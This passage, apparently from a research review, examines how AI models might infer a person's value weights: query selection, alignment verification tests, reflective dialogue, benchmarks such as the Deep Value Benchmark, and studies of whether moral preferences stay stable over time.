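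This is probably because sharper conflicts help with only the first kind of noise. If Ruth makes an error of a fixed size, doubling the differences between two drafts makes her answer more reliable. But if her weights vary, doubling the differences also doubles the effect of that variation, so her answer is no more reliable.

For someone like Ruth, these results support choosing questions by information gain if the system has a few well-chosen dimensions and she already knows what she thinks. The support is weaker for ten dimensions and dilemmas she has never considered, especially since people's answers to moral questions can change from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues did not test any real people. They say that studies with human participants should compare answers to chosen questions with answers to random ones. They also propose a harder baseline, a fixed list of questions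 that proved informative about earlier people.

### A fixed test of an agent's values

A short list of questions can also check whether an agent already has the right values. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a driving test. The aim is to find the smallest set of questions that separates agents whose behaviour is good enough by a person's standards from the rest. The same test should work for any agent, whereas active query selection tailors its questions to one respondent.

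An agent is ε-aligned with a person if, from every starting situation, its behaviour achieves a result within ε of the best possible, measured by that person's values. The test should have as few questions as possible while keeping the chance that a misaligned agent passes and the chance that an aligned agent fails each below a chosen limit.

The agent doesn't need exactly the same weights as the person. Suppose Ruth gives honesty a weight of 0.6 and kindness 0.4, and her assistant will only face cases where one extra unit of honesty means losing one, two, three or four units of kindness. By her weights, it should be blunt when the loss is one unit and gentle otherwise. The first two cases are enough to test this, because any assistant that decides by a weighted sum, and is blunt when the loss is one unit and gentle when it is two, must also be gentle at three and four. An assistant with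 weights of 0.65 and 0.35 would pass the test and act as Ruth wants in all four cases.

The main difficulty is ruling out agents that behave well by luck. An agent that valued nothing would be indifferent between all its options, so it might happen to choose the right one every time. Brown and colleagues therefore accept an agent's values only if every action that is best by those values is also best by the person's. They prove that an exact test exists if the agent always acts on its values and scores situations on the same features as the person. The tester can ask for the agent's weights, the values it assigns to situations, or its preferences between courses of action. If the tester can only ask what the agent would do, an exact test is impossible.

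In some settings, testing whether an agent is aligned takes far fewer questions than learning a reward function. Brown and colleagues prove that a constant number can be enough for the test where active learning needs a number that grows logarithmically. If the tester can design the test environments, watching the agent in two of them can verify its alignment across an infinite family of environments.

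Generating the test still requires knowing the person's value weights. Ruth can't write hers down, so the system would first have to infer them from her judgements. Any mistake in the inferred weights would carry over into the test, and an assistant that shared the mistake could pass.

### Questions that people answer in words

A choice between two drafts gives the system at most one bit of information. If Ruth also explains that she would soften the verdict for a beginner but not for a friend about to publish, the system learns a condition that would take many choices to discover.

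Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, developed a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment to collect such explanations. It assumes that people often work out what they prefer while they are answering, and it tries to help them do so:

1. The system sorts examples of an agent's behaviour into groups and shows the user a typical example from each.
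2. The user says whether each example shows a particular value, such as respect, and explains why.
3. A language model guesses which features the user relied on and suggests others to consider.
4. The user says why these features do or don't matter. If this has changed how they understand the value, they return to the examples and revise their answers.
5. The model judges a separate set of examples and asks the user about the one it is least sure of. It repeats this until it is sure enough about the rest.
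6. With the whole conversation in its prompt, the model judges new examples on the user's behalf.

The fifth step has the same weakness as version-space selection, because the model's prediction may be uncertain for an example that the user would also find hard to decide.

Blair and colleagues tested the system, running on GPT-3.5, in two studies with participants from one university. In the first, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid behaved respectfully towards three other agents, each with its own orchard. In the second, nine people judged what an autonomous vehicle should do in dilemmas adapted from the Moral Machine. To save time, the researchers allowed at most one repeat of the reflection stage and one question about an uncertain example in each dialogue. Each participant then labelled 50 cases, which the researchers used to train and test the other methods.

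The table compares the dialogue with a language model that received examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue, and with two small neural networks, one trained on 30 labels from the person and the other on 30 labels from everybody. The figures for respectful behaviour are balanced accuracy, which gives equal importance to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%.

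| Method | Respectful behaviour | Autonomous vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everybody's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue used only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. It beat explanations alone by 9 points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 in the second (4 to 27), but did clearly worse than both networks on the vehicle dilemmas.

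One reason may be that the networks in the second study received each dilemma as 26 numbers describing features such as who was at risk. With good features supplied, 30 plain judgements led to higher accuracy than a conversation. A different kind of network, which received pictures of the dilemmas instead, reached 67% accuracy with one person's labels, about the same as the dialogue. In the apple study, the network had to infer from a record of every move what might count as respect.

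Another reason Blair and colleagues give is that people disagreed more about respect. They identified 12 features that participants used to judge it, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and only one pair of participants used the same set. This would make other people's labels less useful. However, participants still agreed more than chance would predict, so a good pooled model should have scored above 50%. The actual pooled model scored 48%, which suggests that the network also failed to learn what participants had in common.

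The dialogue used fewer examples than labelling but took longer. In the apple study, the dialogue took an average of 16 minutes, while labelling all 50 cases took less than 14. In the vehicle study, the dialogue averaged about 18 minutes and labelling about 12. For someone who finds it easy to judge cases, 30 quick choices would be less work than a conversation about six of them.

It is also hard to tell why the dialogue helped. It may have clarified participants' views, or it may have given the model more text about each person. It may also have changed the answers the model had to predict. Seven of the 21 people in the apple study went back to the examples after reflecting, and some said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so a model given the conversation had an advantage over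 one without it.

### Descriptions instead of choices

A system could ask even less of Ruth by having her write a paragraph about what she likes. Research on recommending products and media suggests that this can work well. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared written profiles of people's preferences with records of the items they had interacted with. For users with little history, predictions from the text were much better than those from collaborative filtering, the standard method of recommending what similar users liked. The text-based predictions remained competitive as the histories grew.

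The profiles also kept most of their useful information when a language model converted them into a short table of named features. This suggests that a system could store value weights as a readable list instead of a paragraph. Combining the text, the table and the interaction records gave the best predictions, so descriptions and choices each contained information the other lacked.

People may leave a lot out when they describe their interests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with what they read. For 77% of readers, the stated interests included the category they clicked on most. Shuffling the stated interests among the readers still gave a match for 62%, since many people like the same things. The overlap between all the categories readers listed and the ones they read most was only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16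 after shuffling. Most readers could name a main interest, but their lists missed much of the variety in what they read.

People may answer better when asked about a specific option. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) studied a feature of the film site MovieLens that asks members to predict their ratings of films they haven't seen, and found that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. An assistant could similarly ask Ruth how she would feel about sending a particular draft, an easier question than how much she values honesty in general.

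These results extend only partly to value judgements. A taste for horror films distinguishes one person from another, but a list of values would not distinguish Ruth from Karim unless it also covered what they do when honesty and kindness conflict. In the moral dilemma experiment described earlier, predictions improved when participants corrected inferences in words, but they were reacting to statements based on choices they had just made rather than describing themselves from scratch.

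The evidence most relevant to an assistant's replies is discouraging. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people's written descriptions of themselves helped predict which AI responses they would reward. The descriptions didn't measurably improve the predictions. People's written wishes for how AI should behave did slightly better, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. Personal weights estimated from the same people's other conversations didn't help either, so the descriptions may not be the problem. The responses may have given people few chances to act on their stated priorities.

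### Does approval show that a profile is right?

An assistant could show Ruth the profile it has inferred and ask whether it is accurate. She can spot some mistakes, such as a claim that she always puts kindness first. But the film experiment described earlier suggests that her approval would be weak evidence of its accuracy. Fell (2026) found a similar gap between approval and accuracy in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, a study in which 12 people in the UK helped build agents to represent their views on household energy.

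Participants completed a survey about their values, personality and home. GPT-5 used their answers to write a description of each person. In an interview, they corrected the description, answered three test scenarios and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, the system used what the participant had said to update the description and ran the test again. Afterwards, participants and agents separately answered a new set of questions based on five scenarios.

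Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. On the new questions, however, agreement between agent and person about whether to support a proposal ranged from complete to almost none. Only the people ever chose a neutral answer. In one scenario, about charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available, whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. The people worried about needing their car urgently, while the agents stressed the benefits for the grid.

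The agents did best on questions where the participants mostly agreed. An agent can get such questions right just by giving the popular answer. The agents did worst where participants differed, which is where a personal profile should be most useful.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several reasons why people trusted the results. The interviews usually ended after the agent gave a good answer, and participants never saw how it performed on the new questions. People also tend to accept flattering or general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, and to like things they helped to make. Some came to prefer the agent's answer to their own. One participant thought cheaper energy for struggling households should depend on when they use it, partly to discourage them from watching television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would find it hard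 to change their habits, and the participant said the agent had captured everything they wanted.

This last case could be an improvement if the participant had reconsidered and reached a better view, but the agent had not predicted what the participant believed beforehand. A person may agree with the system because it has learned their values or because they have moved towards its answer, and an approval rating doesn't show which happened.

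The study was small, and it can't show that taking part caused the trust because it had no comparison group of people who received agents without helping to build them. People's views on unfamiliar energy policies may also have shifted between the interview and the survey, which would make even a good agent look worse. Neither problem explains why the agents were so much more alike than the people they represented. Participants couldn't have seen this pattern by checking only their own agents.

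Fell recommends telling users where an agent has not been tested, or limiting it to tasks where it has shown good agreement. The assistant could test Ruth's profile by comparing its accuracy with a pooled model's on held-out cases that she judges before seeing any predictions. It could also show her Karim's profile as if it were her own. If she approved of his profile as strongly as hers, her approval would be little evidence that her own profile is accurate.

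## Do the inferred weights hold in new situations?

Suppose the assistant has learned Ruth's weights from 20 choices between replies about poems, and predicts her next few such choices correctly. She then has to write a reference for a former colleague who was often late. The assistant needs to know whether the weights from the poems also apply to the reference.

There are four ways to test this, listed here from easiest to hardest.

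| Test | Example for Ruth | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same set | Two more replies about poems | Most studies described so far, such as Wojtowicz and colleagues, who predicted each choice from the person's other 19 |
| New scenarios in the same domain | Feedback on a friend's singing | A few studies, including *ValuePilot* with 11 unseen household scenarios and Fell with five new energy scenarios |
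| A new domain | The job reference | Hardly anyone; Wojtowicz and colleagues left transfer between domains untested |
| Real conduct | What Ruth sends when the assistant isn't involved | Psychologists, but with values from questionnaires, not weights inferred from judgements |

New pairs from the same set are a weak test, because they tend to repeat any accidental pattern in the first questions. The studies with new scenarios give little evidence that inferred weights hold there. *ValuePilot* used stated weights rather than inferred ones, Fell's agents did worst where people disagreed, and in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, weights estimated from other conversations didn't improve predictions.

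### When a value and a style go together

A value and a style can be as hard to separate as honesty and clarity were earlier. If one reply in every pair was one unit more honest and one unit more formal than the other, a taste for formality would explain Ruth's choices just as well as a concern for honesty. The table shows the Bradley–Terry model's predictions for three sets of weights.

| Weights (honesty, formality) | Chance of picking an honest, formal reply over an evasive, informal one | Chance of picking an honest, informal reply over an evasive, formal one |
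|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 95% | 95% |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 95% | 50% |
| (0, 3) | 95% | 5% |

The three sets of weights disagree only when honesty and formality come apart, as they might when Ruth writes to a close friend.

An equal penalty on both weights would split the credit evenly between honesty and formality, so the predicted chance that Ruth picks the honest, informal reply would be 50%. Other users' data can be used to find a better split. If the variance of honesty weights among those users is four times that of formality weights, honesty gets four times the credit. Weights of 2.4 for honesty and 0.6 for formality would raise the predicted chance to 86%. This is a sensible guess for most users, but it would be wrong for someone who simply likes formal writing.

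A single well-chosen question can reveal more about Ruth's weights than any number of further pairs like the original ones. If she picks an honest, informal reply over an evasive, formal one, the odds of (3, 0) against (0, 3) rise from even to 20 to 1. An assistant that chooses its own questions can ask this one, but a system that learns only from her past messages gets this evidence only if they happen to include such a case.

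The assistant could also ask Ruth for her reasons. Liscio (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, studied systems where people choose between policies and explain their choices. When a person's choice and explanation pointed to different values, the methods gave priority to the explanation and could ask the person about the conflict. This improved the estimates of people's value preferences.

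In ordinary comparisons between chatbot responses, people often choose for reasons other than their values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* examined people's explanations of their preferences in PRISM conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. Even among the quarter of pairs whose responses differed most in the values they expressed, only 10.4% of explanations mentioned values. A system that attributed every choice to values would therefore make many mistakes, although values may have mattered more often than these figures suggest, since people don't always state all their reasons.

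### The Deep Value Benchmark

The *Deep Value Benchmark*, published in November 2025, tests what language models infer when a value and a surface feature always occur together. In one example, a user choosing between AI agents for legal work always chooses an agent that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past mistakes and gives few updates. The model then has to predict which agent the user will choose when the one that avoids harm gives few updates and the one that corrects past mistakes gives frequent updates.

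The benchmark uses 11 values. Five come from Schwartz's list, and six are adapted from the philosopher W. D. Ross's *prima facie* duties, moral duties that can give way to stronger ones in a particular case. The surface features come from 20 pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address. The researchers combined values and features into 400 patterns of preference across eight areas, including healthcare, finance and education. Each model saw up to 40 of a user's choices before each test question. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value when it conflicts with the surface feature, so a model that guesses would score 0.5.

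#### What people checked

Human participants checked the materials in three experiments. In the first, 28 people rated whether each pair of options differed in deep values or in shallow preferences. Their non-neutral ratings matched the intended label 91% of the time for the pairs of values and the 20 pairs of features that the researchers kept. The second was the prediction task described in the first section. In the third, participants learned which combination of value and feature each option was meant to have, and matched options to combinations correctly in 98% of trials.

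However, no human participants did the main task of inferring the user's preference from the ambiguous examples, so we don't know whether people would follow the value more often than the models did.

#### Results for nine models

Every model followed the surface feature more often than the value, and the average score was 0.30. The table also shows two variations that the researchers tried on a smaller set of questions.

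| Model | Standard prompt | Reason before answering | Instruction to follow underlying values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
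| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Larger models did not do reliably better. In five comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same family, the smaller one scored higher in three. Scores were almost the same whether a model saw a handful of examples or 40, which we would expect because every example fits both explanations. The user's preferred value made more difference. Scores were 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement.

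A low score isn't necessarily a mistake, since the examples don't determine the right answer. Someone who always chooses agents with frequent updates may want frequent updates. The researchers acknowledge that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable, and that a perfect link between a value and a surface feature is a worst case. Everyday choices would usually include some exceptions. Under the Bradley–Terry model with the weights above, two exceptions among 20 choices would move the odds between honesty and formality from even to about 400 to 1.

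Even when the models were instructed to follow the user's underlying values, which tells them how to resolve the conflict, their average score rose only to 0.33. When they were given the user's values, they predicted the intended choice about 95% of the time, so their difficulty seems to be in inferring those values from examples. The score may also be low because some surface features resemble values. A wish for frequent updates, for example, might reflect a concern for transparency.

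A weighted sum over a fixed list of values would avoid these low scores, but only because it can't represent a preference for frequent updates. It would make the opposite mistake with a user who chose agents because they gave frequent updates. The method would work better for both kinds of user if it included common surface features alongside the values and asked questions that separate the two.

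All nine models came out between April 2024 and April 2025. There seem to be no published results for newer ones, so the scores may not apply to current models.

*APM* (2026) addresses a related problem in personalising writing style. A system may appear to have learned someone's preferences when it has only applied a stereotype about which kinds of people like which styles. The test links users' attributes to their preferences arbitrarily, so stereotypes don't reliably predict them. It doesn't use real users' judgements, because collecting enough of them would be too expensive.

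### Predicting a person's answers to new questions

The *Deep Value Benchmark* uses invented users, whereas Jiang and colleagues used World Values Survey responses from 93,279 real people. In their early test, described in the first section, a model predicts a person's unseen survey answers. They converted 253 survey questions into statements a person might endorse, such as "I don't believe in life after death". The simpler version of the task groups similar answers, so a model only has to predict, for example, whether someone is satisfied with their life. In the harder version, it must also distinguish "very" from "somewhat" satisfied.

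The table shows accuracy for 800 people whose answers the researchers set aside for testing. It includes the scores for the simpler version given in the first section.

| Method | Simpler version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Majority answer for everyone | 65.0% | 48.7% |
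| Majority answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task, 200 answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographic facts, such as age and income, are not enough to describe an individual's values. The results for GPT-4o only partly support this. Demographics alone worked about as well as 50 of the person's answers in the simpler version, and better than 200 answers in the harder version.

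The trained models provide clearer evidence. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained and tested with people's demographics scored 67.4%, and one trained and tested with value statements from their other answers scored 73.5%. Demographics improved on predicting the majority's answer by about two points, and value statements improved on it by more than eight.

Training was also the main source of improvement. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.3% on the simpler version and 38.0% on the harder one. The trained model learned from only 1,600 people per question but slightly outperformed the method based on similar respondents, which could search about 92,000. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, so newer models may need less training to do as well.

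The test used new questions from the same survey, not a new domain. The known and unknown answers came from the same broad categories, so a model could use a person's trust in strangers to predict their trust in neighbours without learning anything about their priorities. Most of the questions were also about general attitudes, whereas an assistant has to predict what someone would want done when two values conflict. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that static survey questions don't capture the complexity of real interactions.

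### What happens to other values when a model learns one

An assistant could also be adapted to Ruth by training it on examples of honest behaviour, but this could change how it treats values that the examples were not about. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of generalisation. Its results concern trained language models, so they don't show whether a person who cares about honesty also cares about fairness.

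Researchers took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They trained four open models separately on each of 49 of these values, using two methods, one with pairs of better and worse responses and the other with examples of good responses. They then tested every trained model on scenarios where two of the 66 values conflicted.

The effect of training a model on one value is the change in how often it acts on another, as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. Suppose a model acted on fairness in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training on honesty. If this rises to 80%, the effect is 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 points. If it falls to 30%, the effect is −0.5, because the rate fell by 30 of a possible 60 points.

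Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects before training. Their best method worked in three steps:

1. For each value, they had the untrained model write some responses that supported the value and some that opposed it.
2. They recorded the model's internal activity for both kinds of response and took the average difference. This gave a list of numbers representing the value.
3. They measured how similar the lists for two values were, and predicted that training on one would increase support for the other more when the lists were more alike.

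The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The highest correlation this kind of method could reach was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions while the effects of training are not. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05.

So a developer can't rely on the names or definitions of values to predict the side effects of training an assistant for Ruth. The better method gives useful warnings but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The developer could avoid these side effects by keeping Ruth's weights separate from the language model and using them only to choose between drafts.

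### Are a person's priorities the same everywhere?

Even with a perfect method, the weights inferred from Ruth's judgements of poems won't hold for references if her priorities differ between the two. Schwartz's theory suggests that her priorities should be much the same in both. He defined values as "trans-situational goals" that vary in importance, a definition quoted in *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions*. *In Pursuit of Privacy* (2023) interprets this to mean that the relative priorities of a person's values don't depend on the situation, and bases a privacy assistant on that idea.

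Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Values should an Agent Align with?* that people's priorities depend on context. For example, someone who generally puts freedom before safety might put safety first during a pandemic. The researchers also argue that each context needs its own list of values. For a decision about green energy, for instance, people may find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction.

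Their method, *Axies*, finds such values in people's written opinions. Annotators read opinions one at a time and note any values behind them. To limit how much they must read, software repeatedly selects the opinion least like those the group has already seen. The annotators then merge their lists, starting with the most similar values, and define each value that remains.

Two groups of three annotators each made one list of values for relaxing COVID-19 restrictions in the Netherlands and another for a Dutch municipality's energy policy. Two people with a background in policy then rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. For both policies, they rated the values listed for that policy above Schwartz's. For energy policy, Schwartz's values scored about the same as the COVID-19 values.

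This is good evidence that a tailored list is more useful for policy, though it depends on only two raters. It doesn't show that people's priorities change between contexts, because the study did not measure the same person's priorities in both. The later *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) also holds that the decision context strongly influences how people prioritise values. It proposes dividing value inference into identifying the relevant values, estimating each person's preferences between them, and combining different people's preferences.

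#### Changed weights or changed stakes?

The same weights can favour different actions when more is at stake, so the pandemic example doesn't prove that weights change. Suppose someone gives freedom a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4. In ordinary times, a curfew scores −0.5 on freedom and +0.1 on safety, for a total of −0.26, so they oppose it. In a pandemic, the safety score rises to +0.9 and the total to +0.06, so they support it. An observer who saw only the two choices might conclude that the person's priorities had reversed.

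A researcher could tell the two explanations apart only by comparing situations where the differences in the scores are the same. If Ruth accepts a loss of kindness for a gain in honesty when discussing a poem, but refuses the same exchange in a reference, her weights differ between the two situations. The comparison requires scores that mean the same thing in both situations, which is hard to establish.

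*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* gives the most direct evidence on whether general priorities carry over. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed a 21-question survey of Schwartz's values. They also answered questions about concrete situations and ranked the values behind each answer. A language model matched these values to Schwartz's ten, and the researchers checked whether each pair of values had the same order in the person's survey results as in their ranking for the situation.

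A person's own survey predicted correctly about 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. It still predicted better than the surveys of people with very different values, so it contained some information. But an assistant that relied on such a survey to settle conflicts between values would often get them wrong.

Average priorities also changed with the topic. In questions about law, rights and social justice, participants emphasized conformity more than self-direction, with average scores of 0.20 and 0.15. In questions about personal life choices, self-direction scored 0.36 and conformity 0.12.

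These results are compatible with stable weights, however. Participants first selected the values relevant to each question and then ranked them, so a low rank could mean that little was at stake for that value. The changes between topics are averages, so they don't show that any one person's weights reversed. The short survey and the language model's matching would have added errors, which would push the 53% towards chance. The study gives good reason not to use survey profiles as weights, but it is weaker evidence against stable weights.

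#### Weights that depend on the situation

If situations change only which values are relevant, an assistant could keep one set of weights and decide which of them apply to each request. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) supports this approach. In its tests, selecting the values relevant to a request mattered more than having a lot of information about the user. But the tests used invented scenarios, and the system identified relevant values in the same way for everyone, whereas Ruth might see a question of honesty in a request where Karim sees only a question of tact. Models were also harder to steer towards self-enhancement and other priorities that conflict with their helpful defaults, so the approach may serve some users less well.

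If the weights themselves change, the formula needs a separate set for each type of situation c:

u(a, c) = w1(c)·s1(a) + w2(c)·s2(a) + ... + wk(c)·sk(a).

With ten dimensions and five types of situation, the system would have to learn 45 relative weights instead of nine, which is too many to infer from a few judgements.

A compromise is to treat Ruth's weights in different situations as related, just as a hierarchical model treats different people as related. Suppose the average person has an honesty weight of 1 in every situation, and the system has learned that Ruth's is 2.8 for poems. If half of the variance between people is stable across situations, the best guess for her weight for references is 1.9, halfway between 1 and 2.8. The guess is 2.62 if 90% is stable and 1 if none is. The system could estimate the stable share from users who have made judgements in several kinds of situation.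 It would then need only a few questions about references to correct its guess for Ruth.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* gives some support to reusing weights in similar situations. People's stated priorities were most alike within the same culture and topic, and less alike across topics.

### From stated values to conduct

Predicting real conduct is the hardest test for inferred weights, and the best evidence on it comes from psychology. Studies using Schwartz's model have linked people's values to many kinds of everyday behaviour, according to *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*. But participants often report their own behaviour, so the results can reflect how they like to see themselves as well as what they did.

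Some values predict behaviour better than others. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* describes an early comparison in which tradition was strongly related to its corresponding behaviour, but security only marginally to its own. This may be because nearly everyone locks their doors, however much they care about security. An assistant might therefore predict Ruth's behaviour well from some of her values and badly from others, even if all her weights were correct.

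*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of research on value change, reports that a value can affect behaviour only when something in the situation makes it salient. A questionnaire about honesty makes people think about honesty, but they may not think about it while answering email on a busy afternoon. Judgements that an assistant collects from Ruth could have the same problem, because the assistant asks her to think about a conflict she might otherwise overlook.

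Values seem to influence behaviour largely through more specific attitudes. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes an experiment in which people read about hypothetical situations and chose between two actions that expressed different values. People's values were related to how attractive they found each action and to which one they chose, but the relationship with choice disappeared once the researchers accounted for attractiveness. This is another reason to ask Ruth about particular drafts and not rely only on her general weights.

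A mismatch between the inferred weights and a person's behavior is also hard to interpret. If Ruth sends a kind but evasive reply when she is tired, the assistant may have overestimated how much she cares about honesty, or she may have acted against values she still holds. To tell which, the assistant could ask her later whether she would send the same reply again. If it acts on her behalf, it may do better to aim for the reply she would endorse than the one she sent.

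## Do people have stable weights to be found?

Suppose Ruth picks the plain verdict on her friend's poem on Monday and the kind evasion on Thursday, though nothing has happened in between. Every estimate described so far assumes that she had weights before anyone asked, that they stay the same while the system measures them, and that she decides by adding up weighted scores. Any of these assumptions could be wrong on its own. Ruth might have real weights that drift, or she might consistently follow a rule that no weights describe.

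### Asking the same question ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested stability by repeating moral questions over two weeks. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many dependents they had. Each session had 60 comparisons, and participants could complete up to ten sessions. The same six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients switched between left and right and the features reordered at random to make the repeats harder to recognise.

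The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second. They analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that matched the answer the person gave more often.

| Repeated comparisons | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Three meant to be easy | 99.0% to 99.5% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
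| Three meant to be controversial | 89.7% to 95.3% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

Four of the six controversial comparisons actually divided the participants. On those four, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. These figures overstate people's consistency. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would still give their usual answer about 59% of the time, because one side usually comes up more often. In the second study, two answers by the same person to the same controversial comparison would have differed about one time in five.

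Stability also varied widely between people. On the controversial comparisons, it ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any repeated comparison.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one comparison. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, since the patients in one easy comparison differed on all five features and answers were still 99% stable. The best predictor was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry weights to each person's answers and found that people were more stable when their weights gave the two patients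 more widely separated scores, with a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial comparisons.

We would expect this from people with fixed weights and some noise. Under Bradley–Terry, someone whose totals for two options differ by 1.8 picks the better option 86% of the time, however often we ask. Changed answers to close calls are therefore weak evidence against stable weights.

In a second analysis, the researchers tested the weights more directly by fitting a separate model to each session and checking how often two models made the same prediction across all possible comparisons. In the second study, linear models fitted to two sessions from the same person agreed 83% of the time on average. Agreement was 89% for a simulated respondent who applied one fixed rule without noise, and 78% for models of two different people.

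People agreed with themselves only five points more than with each other, which is worrying for personalisation. But the comparison is unfair, because the models of different people were fitted to all their sessions, while each single-session model was fitted to at most 60 answers. Some of the disagreement between a person's sessions is therefore estimation error, as the simulated respondent's 89% shows. The remaining six-point gap could come from changing weights or from noise around fixed ones.

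Preferences between AI responses may be less stable than decisions about kidneys. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. When they had found one response only slightly better, they preferred it again 59% of the time, not far above chance. The sample is tiny, but these judgements are much more like the ones Ruth's assistant would collect than the kidney decisions are.

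### Moral change or noise?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, used a similar design with more people. It analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

The models fitted to a person's sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (rank correlation −0.12). Noise around fixed weights would produce the same disagreement whatever the interval, so some people's priorities probably changed. The researchers then split participants by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median.

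The 147 people who were steady on both measures used relatively few features from the start and relied increasingly on the one that mattered most to them. The 153 who were unsteady on both kept using many features and changed how much weight they gave each. Personal models had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one. In three of four tests, errors for the unsteady group also became more frequent as the training answers aged.

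Even so, in every group, personal models predicted better than a single model trained on everybody's answers. So there was something individual to learn even about unsteady people. The pooled model was a fine-tuned GPT-2, an old language model. Each personal model had well over 100 answers to learn from, so the result doesn't show that a few judgements would be enough.

Deciding which changes an assistant should follow is harder. If someone gradually stops considering how long a patient has been on the waiting list, they may be tired and cutting corners, or they may have concluded that waiting time doesn't matter. An assistant should ignore the first kind of change and adopt the second, but both produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell them apart from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

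The sample may also overstate people's consistency, because most of the 1,410 participants did not return for a third session with valid answers. The study covered only about two weeks, and Keswani and colleagues think larger changes are likely over longer periods, such as the two years between surveys in PRISM-X.

### Does the question create the preference?

Many psychologists doubt that people have a preference on every question before someone asks. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which two equivalent ways of asking produced opposite answers. In one, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the riskier one had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. People chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for, 87% of those who had chosen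 the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

The usual explanation is that people give an attribute more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. A price is in money, so naming one draws attention to the size of the prize. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of cash. If this explanation is right, the weights depend partly on the form of the question. A system that combines Ruth's ratings, rankings and choices assumes that she uses the same weights for all of them, but she might weigh honesty more heavily when rating drafts for accuracy than when choosing which one to send.

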